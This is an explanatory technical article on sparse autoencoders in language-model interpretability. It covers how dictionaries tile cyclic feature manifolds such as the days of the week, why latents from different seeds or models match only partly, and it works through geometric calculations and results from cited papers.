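# How sparse dictionaries divide the same continuous feature differently, and why latents match only partly across models

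## Continuous features, sparse dictionaries and the matching of latents

A sparse dictionary breaks a neural network's internal activity into many simple parts, only a few of which are active at a time, and researchers try to work out what each part represents. Two dictionaries trained by the same procedure on the same network often contain different parts, and dictionaries from two different networks tend to agree even less. Some of this disagreement may come from properties that vary smoothly or run in a cycle, such as the orientation of a curve or the day of the week. A network can represent such a property as a position on a curved shape, which dictionaries can divide in many different ways.

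### From directions to curved shapes

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, called an activation vector, and passes it to the next layer. The vector has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and 4,096 in Meta's Llama 3 8B. Each vector is a point in a space with one dimension per number.

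A feature is a property that the network represents in its activation vectors, whether or not anyone has isolated it. In the simplest account, the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has one fixed direction. An activation vector is a sum of a few of these directions, each multiplied by a number for how strongly the property is present. If "this text is in French" has a direction, a researcher who knows that direction can read off the property by projecting the activation vector onto it.

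The days of the week fit this account badly. Seven unrelated directions would be enough to tell the days apart, but they would lose the fact that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday and that Sunday comes round to Monday again. A circle keeps both. Take two perpendicular directions $u$ and $v$ of length one, number the days from 0 (Monday) to 6 (Sunday), and put day $j$ at

$$f(j) = r\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi j}{7}\,u + \sin\tfrac{2\pi j}{7}\,v\right).$$

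Neighbouring days are then 51.4 degrees apart. The circle in a real network may be less regular, but *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found the days arranged in a cycle in Llama-3.1-8B.

Such a shape is a feature manifold, which is a low-dimensional and usually curved set of activations where position encodes the value of the feature. The circle has an intrinsic dimension of one because a single angle is enough to locate any point on it. Its ambient dimension is two, the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains it.

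An activation vector carries more than one feature at a time. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) writes it as

$$x = \sum_i S_i f_i,$$

where $f_i$ is a point in the small space that belongs to feature $i$, and the matrix $S_i$ places that small space inside the large one. For most inputs most of the $f_i$ are zero. The vector for "Tuesday" in an email might be one point on the weekday circle, plus something for the capital letter, plus something for the tone of the message. Bhalla and colleagues use the same picture with the curvature made explicit, so that an activation is a sum of points on a few manifolds. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, the linear representation hypothesis comes back as a special case. They adopt this as a working model and leave open whether real activations form manifolds in the strict mathematical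 sense.

### The sparse autoencoder

The usual way to obtain a sparse dictionary is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds an activation vector as a sum of a few items from a large stock. It has two halves. In the standard form given by Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the encoder and the decoder are

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

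The encoder subtracts a fixed offset from the activation vector, multiplies the result by a matrix, and adds another fixed offset. ReLU then replaces every negative number with zero, leaving a list $z$ of non-negative numbers, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each number in $z$ by its own direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results. The list $z$ is much longer than the activation vector. Gao and colleagues used up to 16 million entries for GPT-4.

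Training adjusts both halves to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the entries of $z$, which raises the loss whenever an item is used; $\lambda$ sets how strongly. The penalty also pulls all the active entries towards zero, including those that the reconstruction needs at full size. The TopK variant drops the penalty and trains on the reconstruction error alone. Its encoder keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher can choose the number of active items directly. Other designs change the rule for switching an item on; JumpReLU, for instance, learns a separate threshold for each item. None of these losses contains a term for the meaning or shape of a feature.

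A latent is one learned unit of the dictionary, made up of a decoder direction and an activation that sets when and how strongly the direction is used. The direction normally has length one, so the activation alone carries the strength. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes the latent, which a training run produces, from the feature, which belongs to the network being studied. Much of the literature calls both "features", which makes it easy to infer from a difference in the dictionaries' latents that the network's features differ too.

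A dictionary can represent the weekday circle in more than one way. In tiling, several latents cover the circle and each is active on a limited stretch of it: one for each day, for example, or one for the weekend and a few for the working week. Some authors call the cleanest form of tiling "shattering". In subspace capture, a small fixed group of latents acts as a set of axes for the whole plane, and the days differ in how strongly each latent is active. Dilution is the mixed case, in which many overlapping and partly redundant latents cover the circle and no small group accounts for it. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives an example of individual latents on a temperature manifold: one, labelled "Cold weather and its effects", is active at one end, and another, for extreme heat, is active at the other. Each label is accurate but incomplete,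 because a reader could not tell from either one that there is a temperature scale.

### Matching the latents of two dictionaries

The order of the latents in a dictionary is arbitrary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that permuting the rows of the encoder, and the columns of the decoder to match, leaves the function unchanged even though the weights look quite different. Latent 12 of one dictionary therefore has no special relation to latent 12 of another. To compare two dictionaries, one must first pair their latents, using a measure of similarity and a rule for pairing.

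Two measures are common. Decoder similarity is the cosine of the angle between two decoder directions: 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular. Activation similarity records how far two latents are active on the same inputs. For activations $h$ and $h'$, Suvorikova and colleagues use the uncentred cosine

$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}[h h']}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[h^2]\,\mathbb{E}[h'^2]}},$$

and other groups use the Pearson correlation, which subtracts the means first. For latents that are rarely active the means are tiny and the two versions come out close.

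Suvorikova and colleagues prove that either decoder similarity or activation similarity can be 1 while the other is 0, even in dictionaries that reconstruct every activation perfectly. Suppose two latents have the same decoder direction, for Monday, but one is active only in emails and the other only in novels. Their decoder similarity is 1 and their activation similarity is 0. Conversely, if two properties always occur together in fixed proportion, the latents for them are active on the same inputs and have an activation similarity of 1, but their directions may be perpendicular, which would make their decoder similarity 0.

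Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each latent in the first dictionary with its most similar latent in the second, so several latents may share a partner. One-to-one assignment uses each partner only once and chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity, which the Hungarian algorithm finds efficiently. Researchers then usually count a pair as a match only if its similarity passes a threshold, often a cosine of 0.7.

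An example on the circle shows how much these choices matter. Dictionary A has seven latents, one pointing at each day. Dictionary B has four, for Monday–Tuesday, Wednesday–Thursday, Friday–Saturday and Sunday alone, with each two-day latent pointing midway between its days. The Monday and Tuesday latents of A are each 25.7 degrees from the Monday–Tuesday latent of B, a decoder similarity of 0.90. Under nearest-neighbour matching at 0.7, all seven latents of A have a match. Under one-to-one assignment only four can, so the share of A's latents with a match falls from 100% to 57%. If all days are equally frequent, the activation similarity between the Monday latent and the Monday–Tuesday latent is $\sqrt{1/2}$, or 0.71, because the second is also active on Tuesdays.

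The choice of matching rule makes far less difference on real dictionaries of equal size. Paulo and Belrose found that replacing the Hungarian algorithm with nearest neighbours left the share of matched latents essentially unchanged. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports an overlap of 0.978 between the sets of latents that the two rules count as matched, where 1 would mean identical sets.

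The threshold deserves more suspicion. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) added latents from a larger GPT-2 dictionary to a smaller one, one at a time. Latents whose highest cosine similarity with any existing latent was below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction, while those above 0.7 tended to make it worse because they duplicated information already there. This is a sensible reason to use 0.7 for those dictionaries, but the same group settled on 0.4 for Gemma Scope, a published set of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models.

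Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value, so a matching threshold of 0.7 is strict in the full space, but it is lax within a plane. There it admits every direction within 45.6 degrees on either side, about a quarter of the circle. Four evenly spaced latents are enough to give every direction in the plane a match above 0.7, wherever the other dictionary's latents lie. A perfect matching score on a plain circle would therefore be weak evidence that the two dictionaries divide it in the same way. Manifolds with a higher ambient dimension leave more room for real mismatches.

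The published figures also differ in what they count. Paulo and Belrose call a latent shared only if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights both pair it with the same latent, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each case. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports that strict count alongside two looser measures, the average of the highest cosines and the fraction of latents whose highest cosine exceeds 0.7. It also ignores the sign of the cosine, so it could pair a Monday latent with one that points the opposite way on the weekday circle, between Thursday and Friday.

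A yes-or-no count cannot represent the Monday latent from the example, which falls wholly inside a latent of B but makes up only half of it. In a partial match like this, one latent's activity is shared among two or more latents of the other dictionary, or only partly covered by them. Suvorikova and colleagues measured a partial match between two dictionaries of a very small language model using optimal transport, a method that distributes the weight of one dictionary's latents over the other's at the lowest total transport cost. One latent in each dictionary had "mom", "dad" and "my" among its top tokens. On texts about families, 98.75% of the first latent's weight went to the second, but this covered only 54.76% of the second latent's weight.

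### One network, two seeds, different models

"The latents do not match" can refer to three different comparisons, and they do not support the same conclusions.

The narrowest comparison is between two dictionaries of the same network that differ in size, design or seed (the random starting point of the dictionary's training). Both describe the same activation space, so their decoder directions can be compared without any transformation, as Leask and colleagues note. The second comparison is between two networks that differ only in the network's own seed. The weekday circle may exist in both, but it need not lie in the same plane of the activation space or start from the same angle, so a cosine between raw directions is meaningless. The third comparison is between different models, whose activation vectors may not even have the same length. For example, Pythia-70M's have 512 dimensions and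 Pythia-160M's have 768.

For networks of equal width one remedy is to rotate one space onto the other. *Physically Organized Latent Spaces in Unsupervised Autoencoders* (2026), a paper on aerodynamic data, sets out the standard method, orthogonal Procrustes analysis. Feed the same $N$ inputs to both networks, centre the two sets of vectors, stack them as the rows of $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, and look for the rotation or reflection $R$ that minimises

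$$\|Z_1 R - Z_2\|_F^2 ,$$

the sum of the squared distances between corresponding rows. The solution comes from a singular value decomposition: if $Z_1^{\top} Z_2 = U \Sigma V^{\top}$, then $R = U V^{\top}$. Distances and angles survive the move, so whatever error remains reflects a real difference in shape. It matters that the inputs correspond. A regular seven-pointed figure fits onto itself in fourteen ways, seven of them rotations and seven reflections. Knowing which point is Monday still leaves two, the right one and its mirror image, and it takes a second day, such as Tuesday, to decide between them.

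The other remedy is to compare activations instead of directions. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, pair the latents of two models by how well their activations correlate on the same tokens. They then compare the geometry of the paired directions, using measures that a rotation leaves unchanged, such as the table of distances between all pairs of latents within each model. This method requires models that split text into the same tokens. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, avoid this requirement by extending stretches of text until every model's tokens spell out the same string, and comparing the activations at the end of each stretch.

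In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) ran all three comparisons on small models. They matched each latent of Pythia-160M, a transformer, with the latent that had the highest Pearson correlation with it over a million tokens. They looked for matches first in a second set of dictionaries for the same network, then in a Pythia trained from another seed, and then in Mamba, a model of similar size with a different architecture.

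| Comparison | Can decoder directions be compared? | Mean highest correlation in Wang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same network, other dictionary seed | At once | 0.81 |
| Same design, other network seed | After alignment | 0.76 |
| Different architecture | After alignment, if at all | 0.74 |

Most of the shortfall from a perfect score of 1 already appears in the first row, where the network is unchanged. A new network lowers the score by a further 0.05, and a new architecture by another 0.02. The last drop may be somewhat too small, since Mamba has twice as many layers and so offered twice as many candidates. The rough sizes are still informative, because the second and third comparisons also use newly trained dictionaries and so include the variation those introduce.

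Gerasimov and colleagues ask whether, when a latent fails to reappear in a new dictionary for the same network, its direction is missing or training has found another basis for the same region of activation space. Directions are sometimes missing, since the latents that improved the smaller dictionary in Leask and colleagues' experiment carried information that it had left out. Paulo and Belrose attribute the variation between seeds to a loss function with many local optima, and Bhalla and colleagues attribute it to manifolds that allow several equally valid tilings. Both explanations can be true, since equally good tilings would be separate optima.

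Latents from two different networks may also fail to match because one network lacks the feature or gives it another shape. A low matching score does not distinguish this from the case where both networks share the same circle but their dictionaries divide it at different places. Comparing dictionaries trained on the same network shows how much mismatch the dictionaries produce by themselves, and only mismatch beyond that level begins to count as evidence that the networks differ.

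## Why a circle can be divided in many equally good ways

A loss function can determine how many latents cover a circle and how far apart they are without determining where the first one goes. The simplest case is a circle of radius one on which every point is equally frequent. It has $n$ latents, whose decoder directions have length one and are spaced at equal angles of $a = 2\pi/n$. The figures for this circle and its variants are calculated here using only trigonometry, not taken from published results.

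### What a tiling costs

Take a point at an angle $t$ past one latent, on the way to the next. If those two latents rebuild it exactly and all the others stay at zero, their activations must be

$$z_1 = \frac{\sin(a-t)}{\sin a}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{\sin t}{\sin a}.$$

An L1 sparsity penalty charges for the sum of the two,

$$z_1 + z_2 = \frac{\cos(t - a/2)}{\cos(a/2)},$$

which is 1 for a point that lies on a latent and highest halfway between two latents. The average over the gap is

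$$\frac{1}{a}\int_0^a \frac{\cos(t-a/2)}{\cos(a/2)}\,dt = \frac{\tan(a/2)}{a/2}.$$

The weights sum to about 1.273 on average with four latents, 1.055 with eight, and 1.006 with 24. The sum cannot fall below 1, because unit vectors whose weights sum to less than 1 add up to a vector shorter than 1.

Equal spacing gives the lowest loss. A gap of width $g$ contributes $\tan(g/2)/\pi$ to the mean, and since the tangent curves upwards, widening one gap at the expense of another raises the total. The loss constrains the number of latents much less. The excess over 1 shrinks roughly as $\pi^2/3n^2$, so a ninth latent on this circle lowers the loss by only 0.012. The same latent might lower it more on some other feature. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* models training as dividing a limited number of latents among features, according to how common each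 feature is and how fast its loss falls as latents are added. In that model, a small change elsewhere in the dictionary can alter how many latents a circle receives.

The mean loss does not depend on the position of the first latent. Rotating all the latents by the same angle lowers the loss at some points and raises it at others, but leaves the mean unchanged.

This holds even when reconstruction is inexact. Let $R$ be a rotation in the plane of the circle. Suppose we replace the decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ by $R\,W_{\text{dec}}$, the encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ by $W_{\text{enc}}R^{\top}$, and the offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ by $R\,b_{\text{pre}}$. The new autoencoder then has the same activations and the same error at $Rx$ as the old one had at $x$. If the data are as likely at $Rx$ as at $x$, the two autoencoders have the same mean loss. The argument applies to ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU. Every minimum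 of the loss therefore belongs to a continuous family of equally good minima. For eight latents, the family covers rotations from 0 to 45 degrees, after which the same directions repeat with the latents numbered differently.

The condition on the data applies to the whole activation vector, not just the circle. If Saturday tends to occur with words about leisure and Monday with words about meetings, rotating the circle while leaving the other features alone changes the data, and the different ways of dividing the circle may not be equally good.

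TopK has no sparsity penalty, so it leaves even more freedom in how the circle is divided. With two active latents and ideal activations, any set of directions reconstructs the circle exactly, as long as no gap between neighboring directions is 180 degrees or more. Within that limit, even the spacing is arbitrary, except to the extent that the encoder cannot compute some of the codes.

### Eight latents against eight

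If only one of eight latents can be active at a time, each covers a 45-degree arc centred on its own direction. Its activation is the cosine of the angle between that direction and the point.

Mathematicians have studied the closely related problem of approximating a continuous distribution with a few fixed points. Rosenblatt and Roychowdhury (2018), in *Uniform distributions on curves and quantization*, prove that for a uniform distribution on the unit circle, the $n$ points with the lowest mean squared error are evenly spaced, each representing an equal arc. They lie slightly inside the circle, at a radius of $(n/\pi)\sin(\pi/n)$, and for eight points the error is 0.050. The proof puts the first boundary between arcs at angle zero, but any other starting angle would give the same error.

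Suppose a second dictionary also has eight latents but sits 22.5 degrees further round, the largest offset possible. Each of its latents points at a boundary of the first dictionary. The best decoder similarity is $\cos 22.5^\circ$, or 0.92. The firing range that two such latents share is only half of each arc, and their activation similarity, as an uncentred cosine, is

$$\rho = \frac{\frac{\pi}{8}\cos\frac{\pi}{8} + \sin\frac{\pi}{8}}{\frac{\pi}{4} + \sin\frac{\pi}{4}} \approx 0.50.$$

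With a threshold of 0.7, all eight latents match by decoder direction, but none match by activation. Every latent has the same offset, so either all eight match or none do. Activation similarity stays above 0.7 for offsets up to about 13.9 degrees, so if the offset is random, all eight latents would match by activation in roughly 62% of dictionary pairs.

The two measures disagree more when the circle is divided into smaller arcs. For two dictionaries of 24 latents, again half an arc apart, the decoder similarity is 0.99 but the activation similarity is still 0.50.

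The number of active latents also matters. In the exact code, where the two nearest latents together represent each point, every latent is active over 90 degrees instead of 45. The same two dictionaries, still offset by 22.5 degrees, then have an activation similarity of 0.73, and all eight pairs pass.

### Seven latents against five

A rotation could undo an offset between two dictionaries, but not a difference in their number of latents. Suppose one dictionary divides the circle into seven equal arcs and another into five, with one latent active at a time and an arc of each starting at the same point. The arcs are 51.4 degrees wide in the first dictionary and 72 degrees wide in the second. Three of the seven narrow arcs each fall entirely inside a wide arc, and the other four straddle a boundary between two wide arcs.

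| Latents of the seven, counted from the shared edge | Share of the arc inside its best partner | Decoder similarity | Activation similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fourth | 100% | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| First and seventh | 100% | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Third and fifth | 80% | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Second and sixth | 60% | 0.86 | 0.50 |

All seven latents have a match at 0.7 by decoder direction, but only three do by activation. The shared edge is also the most favourable alignment. If no edges coincide, each of the five boundaries cuts a different narrow arc, so five latents straddle a boundary and two fit inside a single wider arc.

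A larger dictionary splits the latents of a smaller one into finer pieces only if every narrow arc fits inside a wide one. On a circle, this requires the smaller number of latents to divide the larger and the edges of the arcs to line up. Dictionaries with four and eight latents can therefore form a hierarchy, but those with five and seven cannot.

### Why the ambient dimension matters

Decoder similarity is this forgiving only within a plane, and many feature manifolds bend through more than two dimensions. A simple example is a loop with four equally weighted harmonics,

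$$f(\theta) = \tfrac12\big(\cos\theta, \sin\theta, \cos 2\theta, \sin 2\theta, \cos 3\theta, \sin 3\theta, \cos 4\theta, \sin 4\theta\big).$$

Its intrinsic dimension is one, like the circle's, but its ambient dimension is eight. Two points on the loop that are $\delta$ apart in angle have a cosine of

$$\tfrac14\big(\cos\delta + \cos 2\delta + \cos 3\delta + \cos 4\delta\big).$$

At 22.5 degrees the decoder similarity is about 0.50, compared with 0.92 on the plain circle. Two dictionaries of eight latents, each latent pointing at the middle of its arc, would now fail the 0.7 threshold on direction as well as on activation, where the similarity is 0.47. If each latent takes the average direction of its arc instead, the decoder similarity is 0.61, which is still below the threshold.

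The rotation argument also applies to the loop. Adding $\varphi$ to $\theta$ rotates the first pair of coordinates by $\varphi$, the second by $2\varphi$, and so on, which is a rotation of the eight-dimensional space. There are as many equally good tilings as before, but they now differ in their decoder directions.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues formally define these ways of representing a manifold. They start from activations that are sums of points on a few manifolds, which they call an additive mixture of manifolds. Each manifold lies in a flat space, and these spaces must overlap if their dimensions add up to more than the activation space has.

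A dictionary captures a manifold $\mathcal{M}$ to precision $\varepsilon$ if there is a fixed group $S^*$, with no more latents than the ambient dimension $k_{\mathcal{M}}$, such that

$$\Big\| x_m - \sum_{i \in S^*} z_i(x_m)\,D_i \Big\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x_m \in \mathcal{M},$$

where $D_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$. One small group must serve for the whole manifold. In shattering the active sets in different places barely overlap, and in dilution they overlap heavily.

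Bhalla and colleagues measure the distinction by fitting a statistical model to patterns of active and inactive latents. After accounting for the rest of the dictionary, the model assigns each pair of latents a coupling, which is positive if they tend to be active together and negative if they exclude each other. The signed cohesion of a group is the average sign of its couplings, between −1 and 1. A small group with cohesion above a threshold $\tau$ counts as capture. A large group counts as shattering if its cohesion is below $-\tau$ and as dilution if its cohesion is between $-\tau$ and $\tau$.

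If eight latents each cover a separate part of a circle, no two fire together, so their cohesion is −1, which is clearly shattering. If the two nearest latents fire at each point instead, 8 of the 28 pairs are neighbours that fire together and the other 20 pairs never do. If the couplings are positive for those 8 pairs and negative for the other 20, the cohesion is −0.43, which counts as shattering when $\tau$ is 0.4 and as dilution when $\tau$ is 0.5. Shattering and dilution are therefore parts of a continuous range, and a regular tiling with some overlap can fall in either.

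### The recovery theorem

Bhalla and colleagues also prove a theorem about when a dictionary captures a manifold. It depends on the dictionary's coherence $\mu$, the largest absolute cosine between any two of its decoder directions. Suppose the manifold lies in a flat space of $k$ dimensions, the dictionary contains $k$ latents that span exactly this space, and

$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k-1}.$$

If the reconstruction error on the manifold is at most $\lambda$, an idealised sparse encoder captures the manifold to a precision proportional to $\lambda$.

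The condition comes from analyzing orthogonal matching pursuit, a classical method that builds a sparse code by repeatedly choosing the latent with the largest inner product with the unexplained part of the vector. Let a point be a weighted sum of the $k$ correct latents, and let $c$ be the largest weight in absolute value. The inner product with the latent that carries this weight is at least $c - (k-1)\mu c$, since each of the other correct latents can cancel at most $\mu c$. For an incorrect latent, the inner product is at most $k\mu c$. The method therefore chooses a correct latent if $1 - (k-1)\mu > k\mu$, which rearranges to the condition above.

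For a circle, $k$ is 2, so $\mu$ must be below one third, and any two latents in the dictionary must be at least 70.5 degrees from parallel or opposite. This rules out tiling a plain circle, because if three latents lie in one plane, some two of them are on lines at most 60 degrees apart and have an absolute cosine of at least 0.5. The theorem covers dictionaries with only one pair of axes for the circle. It does not show that training favors such a dictionary over one with eight tiles.

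The choice of axes is also arbitrary, because any two perpendicular directions in the plane will serve. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) gives the general linear version of this freedom. If the columns of a decoder $W$ are perpendicular unit vectors and $Q$ is any orthogonal matrix of matching size, then $W' = WQ$ gives the same reconstruction of every input, because $WQQ^{\top}W^{\top} = WW^{\top}$. The latent coordinates change from $z$ to $Q^{\top}z$. A linear readout that uses all the coordinates can adjust its weights to compensate, but one that relies on a few coordinates cannot.

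Bhalla and colleagues attribute the instability of learned dictionaries to "multiple equivalent bases or tilings", which correspond to these two kinds of freedom. Different bases belong to capture, and different tilings to shattering and dilution. They offer this as an explanation of earlier findings, not as a theorem. The rotation argument confirms that the mechanism works on a symmetric circle, but it doesn't show how much of the mismatch in real dictionaries comes from it. It also doesn't explain why one dictionary uses seven latents for the circle and another uses five, because the two are not equally good. The exact code has a mean L1 norm of 1.073 with seven latents and 1.156 with five, so the difference in number would have to come from competition with other features or from training that stops early.

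### Which assumptions a trained encoder may not meet

The theorem allows negative coefficients, but the activations of a ReLU or TopK SAE are normally non-negative. Two latents with non-negative activations can represent only points in the wedge between their directions. If a circle is centred on the origin and absent from most inputs, an SAE needs at least three latents in the plane to cover it, and by the argument about three lines, three are already too coherent for the theorem to apply. A fixed offset could move the whole circle into one wedge, but then both latents would be active even on inputs with no weekday in them. An ordinary SAE therefore cannot satisfy the theorem's conditions on a circle, the simplest manifold one would want to apply it to.

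Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the same obstacle in general terms. Because activations cannot be negative, trained dictionaries often contain both a direction and its near opposite, which halves the dictionary's effective size and raises its coherence almost to the maximum. They use a version of TopK that selects activations by absolute value and keeps their signs.

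Coherence is also a maximum over all pairs of latents in the dictionary, so a single nearly parallel pair makes it high. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* found that some Gemma Scope dictionaries have between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the one dictionary it examined more closely, that neighbour was always dead, meaning it was never active on 250 million tokens. Such pairs may do little harm in practice, but the theorem does not apply to dictionaries that contain them.

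A further difficulty comes from the other features in the same activation vector. The theorem treats a point on one manifold by itself, while the SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained on Llama use 64 or more latents at once. Applied to a whole activation with 64 active latents, the classical condition would require $\mu$ below 1/127, or 0.008. No dictionary of that size can achieve this. The Welch bound, which *Deterministic Sensing Matrices in Compressive Sensing* sets out, says that $n$ directions in $m$ dimensions have a coherence of at least

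$$\sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}}.$$

For 32,768 latents in 4,096 dimensions, this is 0.015. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so recovery may still succeed, but it would need another justification.

The last of these assumptions is the idealised encoder, which Bhalla and colleagues state explicitly. Their proof takes the dictionary from SAE training but computes the activations by matching pursuit instead of the SAE's own one-pass encoder. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines the amortisation gap as the quality lost by using a one-pass encoder. The gap vanishes only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for every input. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that an encoder of the usual form must leave a gap for the general sparse recovery problem.

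On a circle, a ReLU latent's activation as a function of the angle is a cosine cut off at some threshold, with a smooth top. The ideal activation in the exact code, $\sin(a-|t|)/\sin a$, has a sharp corner at $t=0$, except when $n=4$, where it becomes $\cos t$. Four latents at right angles can therefore produce the exact code with no threshold, while eight can only approximate theirs. However, *Neuroscience-inspired online unsupervised learning algorithms* (2019) reports that truncated cosines are the optimal overlapping tiles for a circle under a different objective, in the limit of many units.

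Nelson and colleagues try to replace the strict condition by one that real dictionaries can meet. For some $\delta$, the decoder $D$ must nearly preserve the length of a code,

$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \le \|Dz\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|z\|^2,$$

but only for codes $z$ that draw on the latents active in two inputs that actually occur. They add a condition of sufficient variety, under which no two latents may always occur together. If these conditions hold, the codes are nearly identifiable. By this they mean that independent training runs on unlimited data would produce nearly the same latents and activations, apart from their order and sign.

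A plain uniform circle fails one condition or the other. In a tiling with two active latents, points in neighbouring gaps use latents 1 and 2 and latents 2 and 3. These three directions lie in a plane, so some combination of them cancels. With eight latents, for example, $D_1 + D_3 = 1.41\,D_2$. The left-hand inequality then fails for every $\delta$ below 1. If the dictionary instead captures the circle with two signed axes, the lengths are right, but the two latents almost always occur together, which violates the condition of variety. No valid theorem could identify latents that the data leave free to rotate, so this failure is expected. Loops with a higher ambient dimension can avoid the cancellation because three neighbouring latents need not lie in one plane.

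### What should make the latents match again

K-means assigns each data point to the nearest of $K$ centres, so it resembles a dictionary with one active latent at a time. In *Clustering stability*, von Luxburg (2010) analyses an ideal version that always finds the best centres. When the underlying distribution has a unique best solution, the results from different samples converge as the samples grow, but when symmetry allows several, some disagreement remains however much data there is. Von Luxburg adds that natural distributions are rarely perfectly symmetric.

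Uneven density can break the symmetry, but gentle unevenness has very little effect. Suppose the density around the circle is proportional to $1 + \epsilon\cos\theta$, which has a single broad hump. The loss for eight evenly spaced latents repeats every 45 degrees, so the hump's effect averages out exactly and every rotation has the same mean loss. The latents can lower the loss somewhat by crowding towards the hump, but by the same symmetry, the preference for one position over another first appears at the eighth power of $\epsilon$, which for $\epsilon = 0.5$ is 0.004 before a constant factor. To fix the boundaries, the density needs detail about as fine as the tiles themselves, such as a sharp peak or an empty stretch.

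If the data are isolated points, such as seven evenly spaced days with nothing in between, seven latents have one best arrangement, with the boundaries in the gaps. Von Luxburg likewise concludes that very unstable clusterings tend to have boundaries in dense regions, and thinks the converse usually holds in practice, despite artificial counterexamples. Matching still requires the right number of latents. With five latents for seven equally frequent days, two latents must each cover two adjacent days, and there are 14 equally good ways to choose the two pairs. It is an empirical question whether a language model represents the weekdays as isolated points.

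If a manifold has ends, they fix where the division starts. For a uniform line segment, Rosenblatt and Roychowdhury find a single optimal set of $n$ points, the midpoints of $n$ equal pieces. A temperature scale should therefore give more reproducible latents than a cycle does, provided that both dictionaries use the same number of latents for it. If one used seven and the other five, their pieces would disagree exactly as in the table above, since cutting a circle open at an edge shared by both divisions gives a line segment.

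Only one kind of variation in radius fixes the angle of the tiles. If the circle is stretched into an ellipse, the tiles can line up with its long axis. *Quantization for uniform distributions on hexagonal, semicircular, and elliptical curves* (2019) finds that an ellipse has one optimal set of $n$ points when $n$ is even and two when $n$ is odd.

Alternatively, the same angle may occur at many radii, because a feature can vary in strength. This preserves the rotational symmetry. For a uniformly filled disc, *Optimal quantizers for some absolutely continuous probability measures* (2016) finds uncountably many optimal sets of four points, each forming a square, though the derivation relies on a conjecture about the shape of the points' regions.

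Variation in the feature's strength may still change the number of latents. If a threshold gives a ReLU latent the right arc at one radius, the arc will be too wide at larger radii. Four latents at right angles need no threshold and reconstruct points exactly at every radius. This probably explains why the toy SAEs in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* stopped tiling at about two latents per dimension when the radius varied. Two such sets of four can be at most 45 degrees apart, and at that angle the closest latents have a decoder similarity of 0.71 and an activation similarity of 0.76. Both pass a matching threshold of 0.7, so variation in strength could restore the matching score on a plain circle even though the axes would still be arbitrary.

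Even when there is a single best solution, training may not find it. The ordinary K-means algorithm, unlike the ideal one, can stop at a local optimum that depends on where its centres start. In von Luxburg's example, there are two well-separated clusters and three centres, and each cluster starts with at least one centre. About half the runs split the first cluster, and the rest split the second.

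## Experiments on synthetic manifolds

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so when two dictionaries differ, it is hard to tell whether they divide one shape in two ways or represent different shapes. Synthetic data removes this doubt because the researcher builds every activation vector out of known shapes. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses synthetic models for a similar reason, since an SAE's true quality can be computed only on such models.

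### One circle, with 4, 8 and 24 latents

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath used only points from a unit circle to train ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty. They show results for dictionaries of 4, 8 and 24 latents. The decoder directions spread out around the circle, and each latent is active on one arc, which gets shorter as the dictionary grows.

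Finer tiling lowers the loss only slightly. With ideal activations and a penalty weight of $\lambda = 0.1$, which the same group used for spheres, the mean loss is 0.122 for four latents and 0.098 for 24. It cannot go below 0.0975, because a reconstruction of length $\rho$ has an error of at least $(1-\rho)^2$ and a penalty of at least $\lambda\rho$. Their sum is smallest at $\rho = 1 - \lambda/2$, where it equals $\lambda - \lambda^2/4$. Adding more latents to the first four can therefore remove at most about a fifth of the loss.

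Michaud and colleagues nevertheless found that SAEs could use dozens of latents on the circle before the loss levelled off. These SAEs had nothing else to represent, so the extra latents weren't needed for other features. By the same calculation, the losses for 20 and 24 latents differ by only about 0.0002, so two dictionaries could easily end up with different numbers of latents on the same circle.

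### How features compete for latents

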